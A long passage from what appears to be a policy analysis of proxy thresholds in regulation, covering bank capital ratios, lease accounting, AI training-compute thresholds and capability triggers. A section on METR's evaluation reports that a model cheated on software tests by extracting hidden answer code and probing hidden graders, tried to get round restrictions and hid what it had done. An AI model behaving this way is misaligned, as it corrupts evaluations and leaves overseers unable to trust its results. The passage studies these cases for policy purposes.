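Nobody has an independent record of how good each nursing home was, so the inspection studies are better evidence of consistency than of correctness. Banks allow a firmer test of correctness, because some fail. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to central bankers, Haldane and Madouros (2012), both then at the Bank of England, asked whether a simple or a complex measure of a bank's strength had better predicted which banks would fail in the financial crisis. The title refers to the way a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays constant instead of solving equations of motion.

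Both measures compare a bank's capital with its assets. The simple one, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. The complex one, the risk-weighted ratio, first multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness. For example, a bank might have $4 of capital and $100 of assets, half in government bonds with a weight of zero and half in company loans with a weight of 100 percent. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent, but its risk-weighted ratio is 8 percent because the bonds count as zero. If the weights are right, the risk-weighted ratio is more informative.

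The first international agreement on bank capital, reached in Basel in 1988, had five risk weights for assets, and officials could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. Later versions let large banks estimate the weights with their own statistical models. By 2012 a large bank's calculations could depend on several million estimated numbers, many based on at most 20 or 30 years of data.

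Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them collapsed or needed government intervention. These banks had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, than the survivors, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. For 45 banks with fuller data, they also tested the stock-market value of a bank's equity divided by its unweighted assets. On a scale of statistical fit where 1 is perfect, this simple measure scored 0.216 and the official risk-weighted ratio scored 0.023, so even the better measure left most of the pattern of failures unexplained.

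Haldane and Madouros found the opposite among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, and the leverage ratio on its own did not. They suggest two reasons. Risk weights may work better for small banks with ordinary loans. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets for the same amount of capital. If so, the requirement made the leverage ratio a worse predictor of failure. This possibility, which the international sample could not reveal, should worry legislators who write a simple proxy into law.

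A further test shows why a complex measure can predict worse than a simple one. Bank supervisors often rate a bank on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Haldane and Madouros built a statistical model from all five, estimated it on a random sample of 100 American banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times. The model did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and even worse than a forecast that gave every bank the same chance of failing. Only about one bank in 20 failed, so a sample of 100 would contain around five failures, too few to show how much weight each indicator deserves. The model therefore fitted chance patterns in its sample that did not hold for other banks, which statisticians call overfitting. With samples of 1,000 banks, it predicted better than the uniform forecast but still worse than liquidity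 alone.

Later research only partly supports the preference for simple measures. *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a 2014 Bank of England paper by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, reports that simple indicators were often better than complex ones at predicting which banks would fail in the crisis. The journal version gives the leverage ratio and the ratio of loans to deposits as examples. The team also tested "fast-and-frugal" decision trees, short series of yes-or-no questions in which a single answer can settle the matter. These performed about as well as standard regression models, which use more information, and were easier to explain.

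But the best single indicator seems to depend on the sample. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the predictive power of capital ratios varied by type of bank. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, used American data from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that capital predicts failure better than liquidity. Liquidity had been the best indicator in Haldane and Madouros's sampling test, so an agency that relied only on their 2012 speech might have chosen the wrong indicator.

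### Choosing a simple measure without a record of failures

The overfitting result gives an AI regulator a good reason to prefer a crude trigger based on a single number, which at least avoids false precision. A formula that combined training compute, test scores, the number of users and the quality of a developer's security would need a weight for each, and legislators have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the weights.

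The same lack of data makes it impossible to check whether compute is the right measure. Haldane and Madouros could favour the leverage ratio because they knew which 37 banks had got into trouble, and they could also work out where the threshold should have been. Guarding the largest banks against failure in that crisis would have taken a leverage ratio above 7 percent, while a threshold of around 4 percent would have produced the fewest missed failures and false alarms combined. The planned international minimum was 3 percent. Nobody can do this calculation for 10^26 operations, so the bank studies give AI legislators a reason to distrust complicated untested proxies but don't show that compute is a good one.

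Haldane and Madouros thought that an agency with simple rules would still need experts. They wanted fewer supervisors, perhaps far fewer, with much more experience and a shorter rulebook. Britain had been doing the opposite. It had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011, while the returns that banks had to file had grown from about 150 entries in the 1970s to more than 7,500. Haldane and Madouros argued that supervisors busy with many small requirements may have overlooked the risks that could destroy a bank. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, regards the final version of the third Basel agreement as a step back towards simplicity. Haldane and Madouros's proposal would suit an AI agency with only a few posts, if it could fill them with experienced people. But supervisors learn to recognize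 a banking crisis from earlier ones, and an AI regulator has no comparable history to learn from.

### Accountants close to a line

Even the leverage ratio took some expertise to calculate. Banks measure their total assets differently under American and international accounting rules, so the two economists had to adjust the figures as best they could before comparing them. A simple ratio therefore depends on the judgment of the accountants who supply its inputs, and on how they respond to the wording of accounting standards.

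Leases became a standard example. Under the American rules in force until the late 2010s, a company that leased a machine for 75 percent or more of its working life had to record the machine as an asset and the future payments as a debt. Under the international standard, the test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of the machine's life. An American company could keep the debt off its books by signing a lease for 74 percent, provided it also passed the other tests, and its auditor would have little ground to object. Under the international wording, the auditor could argue that 74 percent was plainly the major part, but would have to be confident enough to say so to a client.

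*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, published in 2011 by Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis, reports two experiments in which experienced preparers of financial statements classified a lease under standards that varied in precision. The preparers were less likely to report the lease in the way that flattered the company when the standard was less precise.

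This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Australia and the United States, which differ in much besides their nursing-home rules, because the experimenters could change the standard and keep the rest of the case the same. The result fits Black's account of the firms that responded cautiously to the FSA's principles, and it contradicts Korobkin's self-serving bias, which would suggest more aggressive reporting under the vaguer standard. But the participants were deciding about a hypothetical company, so they had less to gain or lose than a finance director has in practice.

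The experiments did not directly measure consistency or correctness. A cautious preparer may record a debt that an impartial expert would have left out. Two honest preparers may also read "major part" differently, misleading investors who compare their companies. The participants were people who have to comply with a standard, so the results are not evidence about the officials who check compliance.

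If a law required extra safeguards for any AI model that scored 75 percent or more on a test of biological knowledge, a developer whose model scored 76 would have a reason to retrain it until it scored 74, even if that made it no safer. A duty to add safeguards when a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon sets no score to stay below. But a developer will probably interpret that duty cautiously only if it expects somebody competent to question its answer, as companies expect auditors and securities regulators to question their accounts. If an AI agency chose the vaguer wording because it had nobody who could write a precise rule, developers would have little reason for caution.

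## What training-compute thresholds measure and how laws use them

A clerk can apply a compute threshold without interpreting an open term like "meaningful", by comparing the amount of computing used to train a model with the number in the law. The developer has to work out that amount, often before training starts. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers developers of large models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets that part and describe two ways to work out the amount.

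### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model and its data. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer runs a calculation forward through the model to make a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter (roughly, each weight) should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. The total is therefore

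C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Other designs use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number in use.

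The other method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer runs 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. For this chip the Commission's own example assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50 percent:

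25,000 × 8,640,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.07 × 10^26

The run's total compute is just above California's threshold. The first method gives almost the same total, 1.08 × 10^26, for a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, so anyone who knows all the inputs can use one method to check the other.

A small change in one input can move the result across the threshold. If the chips had averaged 45 percent of their peak, the total would have been 0.96 × 10^26. The Commission lets developers use any method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. For this run, that margin runs from 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.39 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold.

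### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure currently available for identifying the models regulators should look at first. Their main reason is that compute correlates with risk, though only indirectly. Researchers have found that as training compute increases, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data, falls in a regular way described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more heavily.

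Every link in that chain is loose. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and the harm that an ability causes depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They prefer it as a filter because of its practical advantages:

- A developer can calculate it cheaply, as a single number.
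- The developer can estimate it before training, early enough to protect the weights against theft while the run is under way.
- Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing how the model works.

They add that compute is harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer cannot train the same design on less compute without making it less capable. Better training methods do gradually lower the compute needed for a given capability. Training costs also rise with compute. At the rental prices they assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold excludes university laboratories and small firms.

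Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They think the details hardly matter, because the largest runs have been growing about fourfold each year. This is reasonable for a developer whose next model will exceed the threshold several times over, but less reassuring for one that plans a run to finish just below it, as a company might lease a machine for 74 percent of its life to stay under a 75 percent accounting threshold.

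They mainly warn that a compute threshold should not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Because compute is a crude proxy, they argue that crossing the threshold should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that the test results should then determine the more burdensome safeguards. They accept some precautions from the start, such as strong security for the weights, if the developer can drop them once tests show that the model is harmless. The EU's law on online platforms is similar. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, but the number of users does not determine what the assessment will find.

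When compute is used this way, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. This limits the losses from the rule's mistakes, which can otherwise cancel out its savings. However, a dangerous model below the threshold does not trigger the tests. Heim and Koessler point out that other laws would still apply to it, but an AI agency that relied on the threshold would have no particular reason to examine it.

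### The lines in the statutes

Most of the American thresholds use nearly the same wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition of a frontier model almost exactly, and both use its revenue test for the heavier duties. The Illinois text cited here predates the governor's signature, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same threshold for the signed act.

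| Law | Date | Compute line | Added conditions | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No revenue test | Rescinded |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Creates a presumption that the developer can contest; no revenue test | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
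| European Commission guidelines under the Act | July 2025 | More than 10^23 floating-point operations | Lower tier; the model must generate language, or images or video from text | Not binding, but the Commission bases enforcement on them |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026; first review due by 1 January 2027 |
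| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, since amended | Same as California | Same revenue test; the model must have a link to New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Same as California | Same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

A law-firm alert on Mondaq reports that the 2023 order is no longer in force. A newer order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" with no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, so each decision again requires expertise.

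The alert also shows how easily someone can misread a plain number. It gives 10^25 as the EU's threshold for general-purpose AI models, but the Act uses that figure only for the upper tier, models with "systemic risk". A company that relied on the alert might think it had no duties under the Act for a language model trained with 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, that model would probably count as general-purpose, so the company would have documentation and copyright duties.

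Setting the lower European threshold took some judgment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the working paper, which had proposed 10^22. The Commission explains that it raised the figure after dropping several small models from its sample, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. Eight models remained, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The largest falls below the new threshold and the smallest above it, because the smallest was trained on about eleven times as much text. The Commission therefore treats the figure as an indication and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not covered even if its training used 10^24 operations.

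New York changed its test before the law took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original version required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The example run above would have met both conditions. Its 25,000 chips running for 100 days use 60 million chip-hours, which cost $108 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume. They also cite an estimate that the computing available for a dollar doubles about every 2.1 years for the chips used in AI. On that trend, an identical run two years later would cost about half as much, and the original test would no longer cover it even though the model would be just as capable.

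The revenue test avoids this problem, but a well-funded young company with little revenue can train a model far above 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties. In California, it would have to publish a short transparency report (the release date, supported languages and intended uses) but not a safety framework.

The caseload may also grow. According to the alert on Mondaq, a handful of models are now above 10^26, and projections put the number at about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a trigger that is easy to apply will become more valuable every year, and an agency with a few experts will find it harder to read everything the trigger brings in.

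### What counts as training

A compute threshold is only as definite as the statute's instructions for counting compute. In AGORA's copy of the California act, the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that pass some test. Somebody has to decide which other modifications are "material". The definition does not mention synthetic data (training material that a model has generated) or models made by merging others.

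California's law and the Illinois bill may differ on whether they cover a company that builds on another company's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^23 of its own. The model's count includes the original run, so it remains a frontier model. In California, the start-up is a "frontier developer" only if it "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing itself, and on the natural reading it has not. The Illinois bill left out those words and covered anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so a lawyer could argue that the bill covers the start-up.

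California's wording also means that a developer can come under the law at the start of a training run, based on its plans, which chip records cannot show.

Heim and Koessler would avoid many of these disputes by counting only pre-training, the large initial run. They argue that researchers established the scaling laws for pre-training compute, that developers and their customers fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep recounting the compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. The largest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures are from 2024. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, its total would double, and their method would miss half of it.

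Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much ability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute. If a developer gets that effect from 1 percent more arithmetic, the compute count barely changes even if the law includes the extra work. Heim and Koessler would set the threshold lower to leave a margin for later improvements, and someone with technical knowledge would have to choose that margin.

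The European Commission tries to settle more of these questions in advance. Its general rule is that developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, it has to count both, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 puts the merged model over the EU's threshold although neither original model exceeded it. Developers need not count safety tests, research that only taught their staff something, or the compute used to generate synthetic data that the public can obtain, so a developer could lower its count by publishing that data.

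The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses 2 × 10^24 more to generate private examples with it and 3 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on those examples. The official count for the smaller model is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the parent. (The parent would be subject to the Act if the developer put it on the EU market.) This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, and the Commission warns that its list may change as the technology does.

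Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

A modifier's duties can thus depend on whether it knows how much compute the original model took. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 before the duties apply. A company that cannot find out can use only a sixth of that amount. The lower limit gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, but the developer may have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Gradual changes can also fall outside the rule. If three companies worked on a model one after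 another and each added 30 percent of the original compute, they would nearly double the total without any of them crossing its limit.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly for the future. The guidelines set no numerical test for who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the developer's computers. They suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor, but leave the answer to be decided case by case.

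A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the rules for general-purpose models cover them (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). This is probably true for a company that trains one model from scratch on public text. When a developer uses distillation, merging or private synthetic data, deciding whether the rules apply takes people who understand both the guidelines and how the model was built. The Commission's guidance did much of that work in advance, as the FSA's guidance did for its principles. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

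### Checking a developer's figure

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses 10^25 operations or it learns that the model will. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The estimate is less precise than it looks, since a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for anything between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25 within the 30 percent margin.

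Developers whose estimates fall below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute but need not notify the Commission. A developer that estimates 0.9 × 10^25 does not have to report it, even though the margin of error allows a true total of 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission therefore receives calculations mainly from companies that have already concluded that the law covers them, and not from the developers most likely to have undercounted, whether through optimism or on purpose.

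The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official who suspects an undercount could ask for the inputs to both formulas. If a developer claims 0.9 × 10^25 operations for a dense model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 4.5 × 10^25, so the claim cannot be right. The calculation is quick, but knowing which inputs to request, and whether the model really is dense, requires an understanding of how companies train these systems.

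Heim and Koessler raise the possibility of involving the companies that rent out computing, which would give regulators a second source of information on training compute, but they do not report a trial. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the training compute the customer rented from it. If the customer used no other provider and that limit is below the threshold, a clerk can close the file. If the limit is above the threshold, the developer may reply that much of the time went on failed experiments and safety tests, which the Commission's rules leave out. The cloud company cannot check this without learning what its customer was doing. The developer may also have rented from several companies, in which case regulators would need records from all of them. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud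 company would have the records.

The American state laws give officials fewer ways to check a developer's training compute. California and New York do not require transparency reports to include it, so a report can omit even the developer's own figure. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs. But the audit checks whether a covered company has met its duties, so a company that says it is below the threshold will not have an auditor. The California Department of Technology, which must consider in its yearly review whether outsiders can verify the definition, collected public comments until June 2026. Outsiders can verify compute only if they can obtain the company's records.

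Outsiders can often tell that the largest models exceed a compute threshold without the developers' own figures. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially reported training compute above 10^25 operations, and independent researchers had estimated that several others, including GPT-4, were also above it. An estimate that is off by a factor of two will still correctly classify a model at ten times the threshold, but it could misclassify one near it.

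New York may be able to get better information without a new law. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The statute lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the office can require more. It could ask for the number of chips, running time, utilisation, parameters and tokens. Developers will pay the office's running costs, and it could hire someone who can check whether these figures are consistent. Still, only companies that accept that the law applies to them will file.

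## Why fixed capability triggers still need expert judgment

Legislators worried about weapons and cyberattacks could write the dangerous abilities into the law instead of a compute threshold. A capability trigger applies a duty to a model once it can do a specified thing, such as guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. It would cover a small model with that ability but not an enormous one without it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on American AI legislation, it also avoids using compute as a proxy, which may stop working as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

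In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, for the reasons Heim and Koessler give. Capabilities are a better guide to danger, so crossing a capability threshold should be the main trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause in development. A risk threshold sets how likely a given level of harm can be before it is unacceptable. American aviation regulators, for example, want failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In theory, risk thresholds are the best basis for deciding on safeguards, but nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model with anything like that confidence.

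Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose which capabilities should count as dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability tests. Choosing those capabilities is difficult because someone has to trace how a capability could lead to harm and find the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. That point depends on likely attackers and society's defences as well as on the model. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them, so neither can easily set the threshold alone. When the paper appeared, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was.

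### From the words of the law to a decision

A law that applies to any model that can give "substantial help" to an untrained person making a pathogen still needs expert judgment. Testers first have to turn that phrase into tasks, and a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be useless to someone in a laboratory. They then have to get the model's best performance, because a clumsy prompt or a missing software tool can hide an ability that a determined user would find. Someone has to mark the answers and judge whether success on the test would carry over to real life. Finally, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before the duty applies.

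The legislature fixes the trigger's wording in advance, but nobody knows how it applies to a particular model until experts have evaluated that model. By Kaplow's test, the trigger is a standard, even though it looks like a rule.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained both a flexible standard and a fixed rule. The standard, its main definition, covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons. The rule was a threshold of 10^26 operations, which companies could apply immediately and were to use until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions.

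Fixed capability triggers still need expert judgment because AI tests have so far been less dependable than radar guns. A patrolman relies on engineers to design and calibrate his radar gun, but he does not have to understand it himself. If a legislature named a test and a passing score, a clerk could read off an AI model's result in the same way, provided the test were as dependable. But AI tests have two problems that radar guns do not. A model may perform differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a test that works on this year's models may not work on next year's.

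Slow testing also raises the break-even point. Suppose the rule in the earlier invented example is a precise capability trigger, and testing a model against it takes 30 days instead of the one day a clerk needed. The saving per case would fall from 30 days to 1, and the break-even point would rise from 18 cases to 540. At 18 cases a year, the agency would take 30 years to break even.

A fixed capability trigger can still be worth having for other reasons. Once companies have built a model, they have strong incentives to decide that its risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold set beforehand makes this harder, and the same should apply to capability triggers. But they add that a threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so regulators may need considerable expertise to check those estimates.

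### One model and three measurements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent organisation that tests AI models. One of its main measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, mostly by paying them to attempt it. It then has the model try each task six times, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

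In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

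METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. If a law placed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the way METR treated the cheating would decide whether the law applied:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
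| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

The figures differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at the longest tasks, solves 8 without cheating, fails 10 and cheats on 12. Its success rate is 27 percent if cheating counts as failure, 44 percent if testers discard those attempts and 67 percent if cheating counts as success. The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 percent for a strong model. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

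The legislature could require testers to count cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly would then seem less capable than it was. A developer could escape the duty because its model cheated more. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so whoever writes them could influence the result.

The best treatment depends on what the law is for. Breaking into the test's hidden files to steal the answer does not show the ability that concerns legislators worried about automated software engineering, but it may be exactly the ability that concerns those worried about cyberattacks. A clerk could not choose among the three numbers without knowing what the model did to get them.

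The law would also have to specify how certain the result must be. The estimate of 71 hours is above the 40-hour line, but its interval starts at 13 hours, so an agency that had to show with confidence that the model exceeded the line would fail. If the law instead required regulation unless testers could rule out a horizon of 40 hours, even the usual method would give a borderline answer, because its interval ends at 40. The same measurement could therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof.

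METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. People with experience of many models weighed incomplete evidence and gave an opinion, as a court does when it decides whether a driver took reasonable care.

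METR had to use even more interpretation to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get round restrictions or hide what it had done, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A law that treated fewer incidents as proof of safety could therefore favour a model that was better at hiding its misbehaviour.

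METR was also not fully independent. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private evidence, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

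### How quickly a test reaches its ceiling

Another defect of a 40-hour trigger is that METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A set of tasks can distinguish two models only if it includes enough tasks that at least one of the models often fails. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

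METR published its original time-horizon measurements in March 2025 and replaced the task suite with a larger one ten months later, on 29 January 2026 (METR, 2026). In its February 2026 progress report, METR already called the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest models were approaching the limit of what it could measure. On 8 May, 99 days after the launch, METR added the warning about measurements above 16 hours to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results. Both suites come from one organisation and mainly cover software work, so tests in other fields may last longer.

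In August 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A legislator who wanted a trigger well above that level might have chosen 16 hours, about seven times as long. Nine months later, METR warned that it could not reliably measure models beyond 16 hours.

A trigger at the top of a test's range may correctly identify the first model to cross it. After that, every strong new model will probably cross it too, and the score will no longer show which ones need closer attention. If the trigger is above the range, as 40 hours would be, the test cannot reliably show whether a model has crossed it.

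Replacing the tasks takes a lot of expert time. The people METR pays to attempt them are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. If a new suite needed 20 tasks of 40 hours each, and three people had to complete each one, the work would take 2,400 hours, or 300 working days, not counting task design or failed attempts. That is half the expert time needed to write the original rule in the earlier example, and the agency would have to spend it again each time models caught up.

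Legislators would also have to decide which version of the test the law refers to. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. A correction like that can move a model across a legal threshold even if the model hasn't changed. If the statute names the version that existed when it passed, the law must keep using that version after it becomes obsolete. If it refers to whatever version METR currently uses, METR's staff decide which models the law covers.

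The measurement that a trigger depends on may not exist. METR says it has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every important release, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Testers have to set up access and choose the software through which the model will work. After about a thousand runs, several people check the runs that look like cheating and may change the scores.

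### Developers judging their own models

Some AI companies have adopted capability triggers as internal policy, so they do most of this judging themselves. OpenAI's 2026 findings on cyberattacks show how much depends on how the company resolves doubt. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) records that on 1 September the company named Astra its first model at that level for cybersecurity.

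The first statement described the limits of OpenAI's knowledge, while the second was a finding about the model. A company that must act when it cannot rule out a danger needs safeguards earlier than one that waits for proof. OpenAI took the cautious course in August and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. But OpenAI had both written the framework and judged whether its own model had crossed the threshold.

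In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had reached the lower of the company's two levels for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher, which concerns novel weapons. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". To check these findings, an official would need to know what a well-resourced group could already do, how much help is significant and when a weapon counts as novel. Again, the developer answered these questions about its own model.

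METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of the danger that its models could automate AI research, gives some idea of the evidence behind such findings. Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR received the draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. It tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions.

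The amount of questioning is a useful guide for a regulator, because even an organisation that specializes in testing AI models needed the developer's help to judge one section of one report.

Koessler and colleagues suggest making such assessments harder to manipulate by splitting them up, so that no single person controls the answer. Separate assessors could estimate how much a model increases the chance of success at each stage of a biological attack, from having the idea to releasing the agent. This does not help if all the assessors are biased in the same direction, however. If the total risk is the product of five estimates, and each assessor lowers theirs by 20 percent, the result is about a third of what it should be. Someone who knows enough to notice the bias still has to review the estimates.

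### A government trigger that nobody outside can read

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, regulators had not yet used capability thresholds. The American government adopted one in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. That threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose only danger was that it could help make a biological weapon would not meet it.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then reads, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the US intelligence agency that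 intercepts communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

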